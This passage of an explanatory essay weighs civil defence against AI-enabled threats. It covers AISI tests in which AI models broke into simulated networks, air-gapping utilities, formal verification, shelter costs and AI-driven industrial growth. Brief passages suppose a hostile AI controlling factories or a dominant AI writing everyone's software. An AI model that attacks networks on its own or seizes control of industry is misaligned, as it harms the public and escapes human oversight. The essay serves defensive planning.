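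The April result was the first time any model had finished The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across its ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The December results are much clearer, because AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time on the same range.

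AISI also estimates how long the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI had few tasks long enough to measure the newest models, so the exact estimates for those models mean little.

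The attacks are cheap. A typical successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest took just over five hours, and AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). At $168 per run, trying a thousand similar networks would cost $168,000. That excludes the cost of first getting into each network and of bypassing the safeguards on public models, which AISI had switched off.

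Zero Energy was in some ways easier to attack than a real company network. Its computers had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. It may have been harder to attack in other ways, because it had none of the old, forgotten equipment that real companies accumulate.

A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network. The mistake makes the result a weaker measure of the models, but it is good evidence against trusting filters, because the separation failed even though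 a security company had helped AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design.

Results were more mixed in tests on real products. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a common browser. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

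### What the tests mean for an isolated plant

All of these ranges give the model a network connection to its targets, so none of them tests whether AI can cross an air gap. But the results suggest that an agent could move quickly through a plant's internal network if an engineer's laptop gave it a lasting connection and nobody noticed. An isolated plant therefore still needs passwords, internal barriers and monitoring.

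Cooling Tower is the range most like a power station or waterworks, but it is a simulation with no active defenders and no penalty for mistakes. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the range with ordinary office computers, so the attempt revealed little about its ability to attack industrial controls. In a real plant, a failed command might trigger an alarm or trip a mechanical safety device. Operators would then know something was wrong and could switch to manual control if they had kept the equipment and skills to do so.

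For now, most attackers don't need to cross air gaps because so much equipment is online. On 7 April 2026 six American agencies confirmed that Iranian hackers were exploiting Internet-connected industrial devices in the water and energy sectors, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. The attacks disrupted some operations. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that these attacks exploited known weaknesses in Internet-facing systems. Disconnecting those systems would stop such attacks, but a more determined attacker would then turn to suppliers and staff.

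### Which systems can be disconnected?

Shelter ventilation is the easiest system to isolate, because a fan can run without outside data. In a small shelter, a person can control it with a switch and a pressure gauge. Many Swiss shelters have ventilators that people can turn with a hand crank if the electricity fails. Adding remote monitoring to such a system saves some labour but gives attackers a way in.

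Waterworks can also run without the Internet, but this takes more labour because staff have to read gauges, adjust chemicals and open valves at sites that a control room used to manage. Nick Andersen, the acting head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that energy utilities can choose to supply one customer instead of another, but water systems can't, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A water company therefore can't easily protect its most important customers by cutting off the rest.

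Power grids are harder to isolate because their parts are far apart and have to work together. Supply must match demand from second to second. Generators make many of the fastest adjustments automatically, without a network, but controllers must decide which power stations should run and how much electricity each line can carry. A grid company can lay its own optical fibres to communicate with these sites. If it has to rent capacity from a telecoms company, the Australian Signals Directorate tells it to encrypt the data and treat the link as hostile. Encryption can stop outsiders from reading or changing commands, but it can't keep the link working if somebody cuts the cable.

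Manual control can restore a grid after a cyberattack. In December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Newer grids may have fewer manual controls and fewer people who know how to use them. Workers also have to travel to the equipment, which would be dangerous during a drone attack or an epidemic. Air gaps can therefore make it harder for people to stay in bunkers, because workers may have to leave shelter to do jobs that a network used to do.

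A hospital can run individual machines, such as ventilators, without a network, but its doctors also need shared information such as test results, scans and lists of allergies. Staff who carry these on paper work more slowly and make more mistakes. After criminals attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, it shut down its computers nationwide and took about four months to recover fully. Hospitals stayed open but cancelled many appointments. Disconnecting a hospital is a reasonable emergency measure, but it would probably harm some patients if it continued for months.

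Payment systems can't be isolated in the same sense, because their purpose is to move information between banks. Without a connection, people can still pay in cash, or by card if the shop stores the payment and sends it later. The shop may not get its money if the customer's account is empty, so banks limit the amounts of stored card payments. These methods can keep people buying food for a while, but they can't replace the whole financial system.

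Isolating a control system may not be enough if the business around it stops. In 2021 a criminal attack affected the accounting and billing computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American east coast. The company shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution, and fuel shortages lasted about a week. Small Wars Journal suggests that a key failure was the lack of a plan to shut down and restart the pipeline manually.

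### How long can utilities run disconnected?

In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate said that, as a target, utilities and other essential services should be able to isolate their vital control systems for three months while still providing critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely. CISA published similar advice in May 2026, with a looser period of "weeks to months", and presented it as a goal for the next few years.

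Three months is a planning target, and many operators will struggle at first, according to the Australian guide. CISA had only begun pilot assessments of operators' plans when it announced its advice, and layoffs had weakened the regional offices that were supposed to help. Three months is also shorter than some of the dangers that shelters are meant for. Horn designed his tent for a year of use. A patient attacker could also wait until the utilities reconnected.

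The guidance from July 2026 explains why preparation takes so long. Operators first have to list the systems a service can't do without and find every connection to them. Many control systems depend on office computers for small but essential functions such as checking passwords or setting clocks. Unless operators move these functions inside the isolated network, disconnecting it may stop the service they are trying to protect. Operators should then rehearse with all vital systems disconnected at once, because testing one system alone may miss its dependence on another. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* also advises water companies to keep a printed copy of the plan.

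Isolation also creates risks. Isolated systems miss security updates, and outside experts can no longer monitor them. Staff use more USB drives to move data, and the computers that check those drives for malicious code may be out of date because they miss updates too. By the earlier estimate, if crossings rose from 20 to 100 a week during isolation, the chance of an infection in three months would be about 12%, higher than in a whole normal year.

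Disconnecting in an emergency also leaves in place any malware that intruders planted earlier. CISA tells operators to assume that attackers will already have some access when a conflict begins. American officials reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Planted malware could act on a timer or when it detects that the connection is gone. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate combines isolation with rebuilding systems, and wants operators to store tested copies of their software offline. A system built from trusted parts and never connected to a network would avoid much of this problem, but most existing infrastructure didn't start that way.

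### Buterin's case that defenders will win

Monroe thought air gaps were necessary because he assumed attackers can hack anything. Vitalik Buterin disagrees. He thinks cybersecurity will end up strongly favouring defenders, and that a computer could then stay online without being easy to hack.

He starts from the fact that software has a finite number of flaws, and a developer can look for them before anyone else sees the program. If only attackers have an excellent AI tool for finding bugs, they will find many flaws in existing software. But if developers have one too, they can run it on every new version and release the program only when it finds nothing. Irregular's tests are a small example of this, since Irregular is telling the people responsible for the products about the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found.

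Searching can still miss something, so Buterin also relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The proof has to cover every possible input:

$$\text{for every input } x: \quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

Here P is a condition on the input x, f(x) is the program's output and Q is the property the output must have. For a shelter, the specification might be that the program runs the fan at full speed whenever the pressure sensor reads below a certain level. Testing can't establish this for all inputs if there are too many to try. Two 32-bit sensor readings have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need 585 years.

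Formal verification already works for small programs. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core that keeps programs on the same computer separate. In later tests for DARPA, the American military research agency, hackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer couldn't break out of it to interfere with the flight. The proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At the same rate, a system of 10 million lines would take 23,000 person-years, so hardly anyone verifies large programs.

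AI could cut that cost by writing the proofs. People wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a small, separate program can check each step, but they would still have to trust the checker and the specification. A correct proof that the fan speeds up when the sensor shows low pressure doesn't help if the sensor is broken.

Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as described. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws that let programs on most modern processors read data they shouldn't be able to access. Buterin therefore wants manufacturers to design critical hardware so that others can check it. He mentions IRIS, a project that inspects chips with infrared light. These inspections could reveal some kinds of tampering done before delivery, which an air gap can't prevent, but the images are too coarse to show individual transistors.

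He expects some flaws to remain even in the long run, because people may fail to describe what they want a program to do and companies will keep writing unimportant software cheaply. He doesn't think either exception applies to whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive". This is convincing for a fan controller, whose job can be described in a few sentences. It is less convincing for a power grid or a hospital, where thousands of people give legitimate commands and software has to decide which to accept.

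An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a flaw in the software. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing, in which attackers trick people with false messages, and the misuse of valid accounts. Better software can limit the damage, for example by requiring a physical key to log in, but proving that a program obeys its authorised users doesn't protect against an attacker who logs in as one of them.

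Buterin supports his optimism with a chart of falling bug counts per thousand lines of well-made code. The figures are weak evidence because an AI research tool compiled them, and they describe the best techniques rather than ordinary practice. A program with a tenth as many bugs per line also has the same total if it is ten times as long. Buterin acknowledges that most experts are less optimistic.

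The argument also depends on defenders having AI roughly as good as the attacker's. AISI's tests partly support this assumption, at least when the attackers are criminals. In 2025, freely downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability, and AISI later found a smaller gap. Companies with early access to the best models therefore have some months to find flaws first. An AI system in the position of Consensus-1 would reverse this advantage, because it would be ahead of everyone else and might write their software.

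### Patches and old equipment

Even if developers find a flaw first, every owner of the software still has to install the patch that fixes it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. After a year, 8% were still open. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took five days on average to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2023. These figures predate the current AI models, which could speed up both attacks and patching. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

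How much faster patching helps depends on how quickly attackers act. If AI let defenders patch half their systems in 12 hours instead of 55 days, they would be far safer against an attacker who needs five days. But if the attacker needed only one hour, nearly all the systems would still be vulnerable. A published patch can also help attackers by revealing the flaw it fixes, so defenders do best when they install it everywhere before anyone can study it. That is realistic for phones but much less so for power stations, where an update may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

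Buterin's case is weakest for industrial equipment. Many of the computers that control pumps, valves and switches are decades old. Some can't run modern security software, and some manufacturers no longer provide patches or no longer exist. If a controller lasts 20 years and a utility replaces an equal share each year, half of today's controllers will still be in use in ten years, however good new software becomes. Automated factories might build replacements faster, but engineers would still have to install and test them without interrupting the supply of water or power.

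The NCSC advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively. For a controller that only has to run one pump, this is usually practical and cheaper than replacement. The operator can keep a verified program on a newer computer at the boundary, or use a data diode to send out readings. The old controller is still just as vulnerable to anyone who can plug something into it, so its security also depends on the locks on the pump house and the checks on visiting engineers.

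## Could shelters and equipment be made for everyone, and would AI-run industry change the answer?

Monroe thought there weren't enough resources to protect everyone, but a few countries already have shelters against bombs and fallout for most or all of their people.

### Countries with a place for almost everyone

Switzerland has about 370,000 shelters, in principle enough for its whole population, according to the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*. A typical shelter is a concrete room for between five and fifty people in the basement of a house or block of flats, with blast doors, an emergency exit, a fan and a gas filter. In peacetime residents use it as a storeroom or workshop, but the owner must be able to make it ready within five days. Switzerland set the goal of a place for everyone in the 1960s, but some inner cities and outlying areas still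 have too few places.

Finland finished counting its shelters in 2023 and found 50,500, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023), with 4.8 million places for 5.5 million people. Finnish law has required shelters under blocks of flats and offices since the 1950s, and owners must be able to open them within 72 hours. IEU Monitoring (2025) reports that a government study of 245 inspections found a small number of shelters that would miss this deadline, for example because nobody could repair a sewer valve in time. Owners' negligence often causes such problems.

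Sweden has about 64,000 shelters with room for around seven million of its ten and a half million people, according to *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, a guide from MCF, the Swedish civil defence agency. Energy Daily reports that Norway and Israel also have wide access to shelters, and quotes an analyst who says these countries all have either a tradition of neutrality or a difficult strategic position. Israel has required safe rooms in new homes since Iraqi missiles hit its cities in the early 1990s, but millions of people in older buildings still have no shelter.

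Finland and Switzerland together have about 0.2% of the world's population, and their shelters still took a long time to build. Switzerland built roughly nine million places in 60 years, or 150,000 a year, which is enough each year for 1.7% of today's residents. Finland averaged about 1.2% a year. Both countries rely on builders to add shelters to new buildings, and countries replace their buildings slowly. A country that copied the Swiss rules now would probably finish in the 2080s. Ukraine, whose need is much more urgent, had shelters for only about half its population in late 2025, and DevelopmentAid's *Finland commits €11M for Ukraine civil defence shelters* reports that a comprehensive network would take at least a decade.

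### What a basic place costs

Swiss owners who don't build a required shelter pay a fee of 1,400 francs (about $1,750) per place. The office's fact sheet, *Faktenblatt Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025), says the fee reflects the current extra cost of including a shelter in a new building.

Finnish and Estonian figures are similar. In 2013 the shelter requirement added less than €30 to the cost of each square metre of Finnish housing, according to Betoni's *Obligation to build civil defence shelters is a question of values* (2013). Finnish shelters take up about 2% of a building's floor area and allow 0.75 square metres per person, so there is one place for every 37.5 square metres of housing, and each place costs less than €1,125. ERR News' *Interior ministry's draft shelter regulation raises construction costs of buildings* puts the cost of a shelter in Estonia at €1,600 to €3,200 per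 square metre, or €1,200 to €2,400 a place with the same space per person.

These prices are low because the shelter shares a building site, excavation and construction crew with the building above it. Adding a safe room to an existing Israeli flat commonly costs more than 100,000 shekels (over $30,000), or about $10,000 a head for a family of three. Private bunkers cost more still. Ron Hubbard, who owns a bunker factory in Texas, says his prices run from $20,000 to several million dollars and average $500,000 (Mendoza, 2024, *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now*). He sells about one a day. The American market for bomb and fallout shelters was worth $137 million in 2023, which would pay for about 78,000 places at the Swiss price.

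A place in a Swiss or Finnish shelter is also basic. It provides a bunk and a dry toilet in a crowded concrete room, and the Swiss authorities plan for stays of a few hours to a few days.

### Plans that governments dropped, and new ones

The United States considered shelters for its whole population during the Cold War. In 1957 the Gaither committee, a group of experts advising President Eisenhower, recommended spending about $25 billion on fallout shelters, roughly 5% of a year's national output. That was about $145 per American, or $1,700 in today's money, almost exactly the Swiss price. Eisenhower declined, and the Kennedy administration chose a much cheaper program of finding existing basements that gave some protection, putting up signs and stocking them with biscuits and water. By the 1970s the government had stopped replacing the supplies.

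West Germany passed a law in 1965 that would have required shelters in new homes, then suspended it to save money. The country never had shelter places for more than about 4% of its people. Germany has since dismantled many of these shelters, and the rest have room for 480,000 people, or 0.6% of the population.

Cost was only one reason. Sam Lair, a researcher quoted by Mendoza, says American leaders stopped talking about shelters because the subject makes people think about what happens after a nuclear war. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the Los Alamos laboratory, mention civil defence as one possible answer to AI-enabled threats, but warn of a broader historical "deep reluctance" to pay in advance for protection against dangers that may never arrive.

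The war in Ukraine has weakened that reluctance in Europe. Norway's government announced in January 2025 that it would bring back the shelter requirement for new buildings, which it had dropped in 1998. In June 2025 Ralph Tiesler, the head of Germany's civil protection office, proposed creating a million shelter places quickly by adapting tunnels, underground stations and car parks. That would cover little more than 1% of Germans, and Tiesler has said a network of new bunkers would take at least a generation to build.

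Switzerland is mostly maintaining the shelters it already has. Ventilation systems more than 40 years old need replacing, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to modernise shelters amid global conflicts* reports that the cantons have about 880 million francs from past fees to spend on renewal. The 1,400-franc fee took effect in January 2026; in Basel it had been 800 francs, according to the Canton of Basel-Stadt's *Verordnung über den Zivilschutz (VZS); Teilrevision* (2025). Areas that are short of shelter places can now require shelters in smaller residential buildings than before.

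### Sealed shelters and laboratory standards

Ulrik Horn's inflatable tent, meant to keep contaminated air out for a year, costs about $7,700 a person in materials if six people share it. At that price, tents for all 340 million Americans would cost $2.6 trillion, or about 8% of annual US output. Tents for all 8.2 billion people in the world would cost $63 trillion, a little over half of annual global output.

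Poor countries couldn't afford their share of this. Americans produce $7,700 of goods and services per person in about a month. Indians take more than two and a half years to produce that much, and people in the poorest countries take about a decade.

Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and catastrophic risks, started from a much higher standard in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020). He asked whether rich countries could live in buildings like BSL-4 laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens. Workers there wear positive-pressure suits and go through heavy sterilisation on the way in and out, and powerful filters clean the air. The buildings cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot, which Shulman compares with a median home price of nearly $1,000 per square foot in San Francisco. He expects mass production to cut the cost severalfold,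 since designers and regulators now treat almost every one of these laboratories as a special case.

He guesses that some rich countries could do this with today's technology if they had years of warning and mobilised as they did in the Second World War, putting most of their economic output into the change. He doesn't think any country would spend so much on a speculative danger. Growing food at the same standard would be especially expensive, because feeding one person takes thousands of square feet of greenhouse. People could reduce the cost by sterilising food grown outside and working in suits or through remotely controlled machines.

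The table compares these options at 100 square feet of laboratory-standard space per person, about the figure Shulman gives for housing in India.

| Equipment | Cost per person | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirator | $50 | $17 billion (0.05% of a year's output) | $410 billion (0.3%) |
| Swiss-style place in a new building | $1,750 | $0.6 trillion (2%) | $14 trillion (12%) |
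| Horn's tent, materials only | $7,700 | $2.6 trillion (8%) | $63 trillion (53%) |
| 100 square feet at BSL-4 prices | $70,000–120,000 | $24–41 trillion (80–130%) | $570–980 trillion (5–8 years' output) |

Monroe seems to have been wrong about resources for the cheaper equipment, but closer to right about well-built underground homes. If the Western world has a billion people, Horn's tents would cost it about $7.7 trillion, or roughly an eighth of a year's output. That is a huge sum, but a smaller share of output than several countries spent on war in the 1940s. The tents wouldn't protect against drones or bombs, so a country that feared those too would also have to pay for concrete.

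Even at these prices, laboratory standards don't prevent every accident. Shulman estimates that BSL-4 laboratories have one accident per several hundred person-years of work. At one per 300 person-years, 340 million people would have more than a million accidents a year. Few of these would necessarily infect anyone, and Shulman thinks research could lower the rate a good deal. But a whole population, including small children, would probably find it harder to keep to these standards all day than trained laboratory workers do during working hours.

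Shulman expected advanced AI and robotics to make physical protection more affordable, because they could multiply total wealth many times. A society that rich might separate indoor from outdoor air just to make the air more pleasant, and a serious biological threat would be reason enough to do so. Robots could also keep doing physical work that would expose people to infection.

### Factories that changed quickly without AI

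American aircraft production in the Second World War is the best-known example of a fast industrial conversion. Factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and 86,000 in 1943. Output doubled every nine or ten months on average over those three years, then grew only 12% in 1944. The government achieved this partly by halting other production. Carmakers built no civilian cars after February 1942, and at the peak about 40% of national output went to the war.

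Even so, the largest projects took years. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach one bomber an hour there until 1944.

Production of simple goods can expand much faster. China made about 20 million face masks a day before the COVID outbreak and reported 116 million a day by the end of February 2020. Fewer than 2 million of those were medical N95s, which need a finer filter material made on specialised machines. The American manufacturer 3M raised its US output of N95s from about 22 million a month in January 2020 to about 95 million a month by the end of the year. Horn's tent is harder to make than a mask but easier than a bomber. The plastic shell and fan are simple, but 8 billion people in groups of six would need 1.3 billion tents and, with five filters in each, nearly 7 billion high-efficiency filters.

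This history suggests that a determined United States could equip itself without advanced AI. Spending 5% of its output on Horn's tents would pay for about 200 million places a year. It might finish in four or five years, including two or three to convert factories. Persuading a government to begin before an attack would be harder, since Americans in 1942 were already at war.

### How automated industry could grow

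Today's economies can't expand this way for long because they run out of workers. A company that doubles its machinery without doubling its staff gets much less than twice the output. If robots could do all the work, a factory could also make its own workforce. The process would then run in a loop:

1. Robots mine materials, generate power and run factories.
2. The factories make more robots, machines and power stations.
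3. The new equipment does the same work as the old, so production grows in proportion to its size.

Growth of this kind is exponential, like that of bacteria with unlimited food. If output grows at a continuous rate g per year, it doubles in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

years, so a growth rate of 0.69 corresponds to a doubling time of one year.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, described three stages of AI-driven industrial growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI directs human workers more efficiently, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the whole system copies itself about once a year. In the third, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last stage is the most speculative because it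 relies on comparisons with living cells and on past trends in manufacturing costs.

Damon Binder, who works at the same foundation as Snyder-Beattie, made a more detailed estimate of the second stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. From these tables and the equipment each industry owns, he calculated that the whole system could reproduce itself about once a year with 2017 production methods if robots and computers replaced people. Today's growth is much slower mainly because we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

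The cost of robots doesn't slow industrial growth much. Binder assumes $30,000 for a robot that works around the clock. If it replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. In his longer, more technical series, which begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, he finds that the economy would still double in just over two years even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects.

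| What Binder assumes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Today's methods, with all output reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same, with half of output going to people | 20 months |
| The same methods, but no fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Methods redesigned for robots | 4–8 months |
| Solar power built for rapid copying, with decades of further engineering | 10 days to a month |

The 4–8 month estimate comes from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*. It assumes that industry does without offices and other things only human workers need, that average factories get closer to the best ones, and that factories use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine built to last 30 years would be wasteful in an economy set to grow thousands of times larger within a decade or so. The last row covers energy alone. Binder says robots and computer chips have longer supply chains and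 might hold back the rest of the economy.

The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth. The disagreement is mostly about whether full automation will happen. Binder assumes AI that can do any cognitive job at a competitive price, but he admits that current systems are not close to this and that he has failed to automate his own job. Vasco Grilo, who posted a Forethought podcast episode featuring Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the tables show how much steel a robot factory needs but contain no evidence about when a robot will be able to install a ventilation duct in an old basement.

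### What would slow it down

Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machines that make other machines. Binder therefore expects the first doubling to take much longer than a year. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations are expensive and the economy already has many. Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts for other machines, are also in short supply.

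Energy is the tightest limit on growth in Binder's calculations. In an economy that runs on today's solar panels, the power industry needs 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, far longer than any other industry, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*. Binder estimates that free energy would raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then be the main limits on growth.

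Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in the cost of raw materials would have little effect. Oil is an exception, because building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. A commenter on the first part of Binder's series thinks advanced computer chips could be the main obstacle, since chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, though he had not studied them in detail.

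Most shelters don't need advanced chips. If each person's place in a concrete shelter took two cubic metres of concrete, places for 8 billion people would need 16 billion cubic metres, slightly more than the world now pours in a year. Food would be harder to provide. Horn's budget includes supplies, and one family can easily buy a year's worth, but storing a year's food for everyone would take an entire extra harvest, and the world's cereal stocks are only about 30% of annual use. More factories would help only indirectly, by making fertiliser or greenhouses.

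Construction also takes time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Shelters can be much quicker to build. In a new building where the ground is already open, Finnish builders need one to two weeks to construct a small shelter on site, or three days with precast parts. Digging under an occupied block of flats is much slower.

Permits could matter more for shelters than for other industry. Binder argues that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to another. But a concrete shelter has to be near the people who will use it, so a city that refuses permission, or takes five years to grant it, leaves its residents without one. Tents and masks mostly avoid this problem because a country can import them.

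Robot production in 2026 is tiny compared with what these forecasts require. Factories install about half a million industrial robots a year, mostly fixed arms that repeat programmed movements. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Annual output would have to double almost ten times to reach the million a month in *AI 2027*.

### How long 8 billion places would take

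Suppose that factories start by making r shelter places a year and that their output doubles every T years. After t years, they will have made

$$\text{total built} = \frac{rT}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/T} - 1\right)$$

places. The table shows how long it would take to reach three targets from a start of 10 million places a year. That is a generous start. At $7,700 a place it would cost $77 billion a year, more than 500 times what Americans spent on shelters in 2023.

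| People to equip | No growth | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million essential workers | 4 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 340 million (United States) | 34 years | 7.4 years | 4.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 billion (world) | 800 years | 16 years | 9.1 years | 5.1 years |

With yearly doubling, most of the world's shelter places would be built near the end. Only 450 million people, or under 6%, would have one after five years. Coverage would pass half just after the eighth year, and the last year alone would add about 4 billion places. Someone would have to decide who goes first, and nearly everyone would be unprotected if an attack came in year five.

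A slow start adds several years. If shelter production followed Binder's path for electricity, with a first doubling in four years, a second in two and then one every year, building 8 billion places would take about 13 years. All of these periods start only once AI can do the work, and Binder says nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050.

Spending enough at the start to build ten times as many places in the first year would cut the nine-year wait by only about three years and four months, because a tenfold increase is only about 3.3 doublings. It would still protect many more people early, with 144 million places in the first year instead of 14 million.

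Growing quickly also conflicts with protecting people soon, because a machine that is making shelters isn't making more machines. If output doubles yearly, machinery that spends four years copying itself grows 16-fold, so the quickest way to finish 8 billion places is to build almost none at first and convert the factories near the end. Economists call a version of this result the turnpike theorem. A government that followed this plan would have the fewest shelters in the years when powerful AI was new. Companies would have a similar incentive to put growth first, since Binder expects them to reinvest most of their output to keep up with competitors.

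Shelters might even become more expensive for a while. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers in the early years, which would push up the prices of physical goods. A country that wanted cheap shelters might do better to order them before prices rise.

### Weapons from the same factories

An economy that can double its output of shelters every year can do the same with weapons, so a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Binder notes that the American military paid for early versions of these tables to learn how quickly industry could produce arms. He thinks an automated economy would outproduce its rivals in everything from artillery shells to drones, and that a small country with such an economy could have more firepower than a much larger country without one.

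The earlier estimates for drones and bombs illustrate the value of a head start. They put the cost of a shelter place at $5,000 and the cost of reaching one person in the open at $4,000. If attackers and defenders spent the same amount and grew at the same rate, the attacker could reach five people in the open for every four the defender sheltered, however fast they grew. The defender would be safe from drones only once nearly everyone had a place, which would take nine years on the yearly path.

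People already in shelters are more expensive to reach, so the attacker has to outspend the defender:

| Where people are | Attacker's cost per person | Spending needed, relative to the defender's | Head start with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters for 75 | $6,000 | 1.2 times | 3 months |
| Shelters for 15, three bombs each | $10,000 | 2 times | 1 year |
| Shelters for 15, nine bombs each | $30,000 | 6 times | 2.6 years |

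If output doubled every six months, these head starts would be half as long. Small, scattered shelters therefore give some protection against a rival slightly ahead, but very little against one several years ahead. The attacker also chooses the date, so it can spend years building factories and switch them to weapons at the last moment, while the defender has to guess when to switch to shelters. This is why Monroe's plan needs defenders with far more industry, and why more growth would make things worse if a hostile AI controlled the factories.

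Faster growth helps defenders more than attackers when the threat is a pathogen. A pathogen copies itself, so an attacker who has made one gains little from owning a thousand times as many factories, while defenders need masks, filters and lamps in proportion to the population. The $77 billion that would buy 10 million of Horn's places in the first year would buy 1.5 billion respirators at $50 each. If production then doubled every year, everyone in the world could have one in a little over two years, and even with no growth it would take about five.

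## How long could people live sealed off, and who would keep essential services running?

Even if everyone had a mask and a place in a shelter, they would have to stay alive until it was safe to go out. How long that takes depends on what happens outside. After a drone attack, people would have to wait for an army to clear the streets. If a pathogen spread only between people, the wait would last until the outbreak died out or scientists developed a vaccine or drug. If mirror bacteria had settled in the soil, it could last many years.

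COVID gives a rough idea of how long people might wait for a vaccine. Regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. It took most of another year for half the world's people to receive a dose.

An outbreak might die out sooner. If everyone stays in groups of six, an infection lasts three weeks, and the members of a group catch it one after another, the last person recovers after 18 weeks. But this works only if nobody moves between groups, and some people have to leave their groups to keep the others alive.

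### What one person needs for a year

People die after about three minutes without air, three days without water, and three weeks to three months without food, according to Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, the RAND study of masks and sealed shelters. A basic budget for one adult looks like this:

| Need | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Food, as dry grain | 2,100 kilocalories, or 0.6 kg | 220 kg |
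| Drinking water | 3 litres | 1,100 litres |
| Water for cooking and washing | 12 litres | 4,400 litres |
| Fresh air | 104 cubic metres | 38,000 cubic metres |
| Electricity | 1 kWh | 365 kWh |
| Urine and faeces to remove | 1.6 kg | 600 kg |

The food and water figures follow the minimum standards that aid agencies use in refugee camps. The air figure is the supply needed to keep carbon dioxide below 0.5%. The electricity figure is an assumption and covers a fan, a few lights and a little cooking, but no heating. A diesel generator would burn about 120 litres of fuel to produce that much.

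Moving the air takes surprisingly little power. If five filters in series resist the flow with a pressure of 1,250 pascals, and the fan turns a fifth of its electricity into useful work, each person needs

$$\frac{1250 \times 0.0012}{0.2} \approx 7.5 \text{ watts}$$

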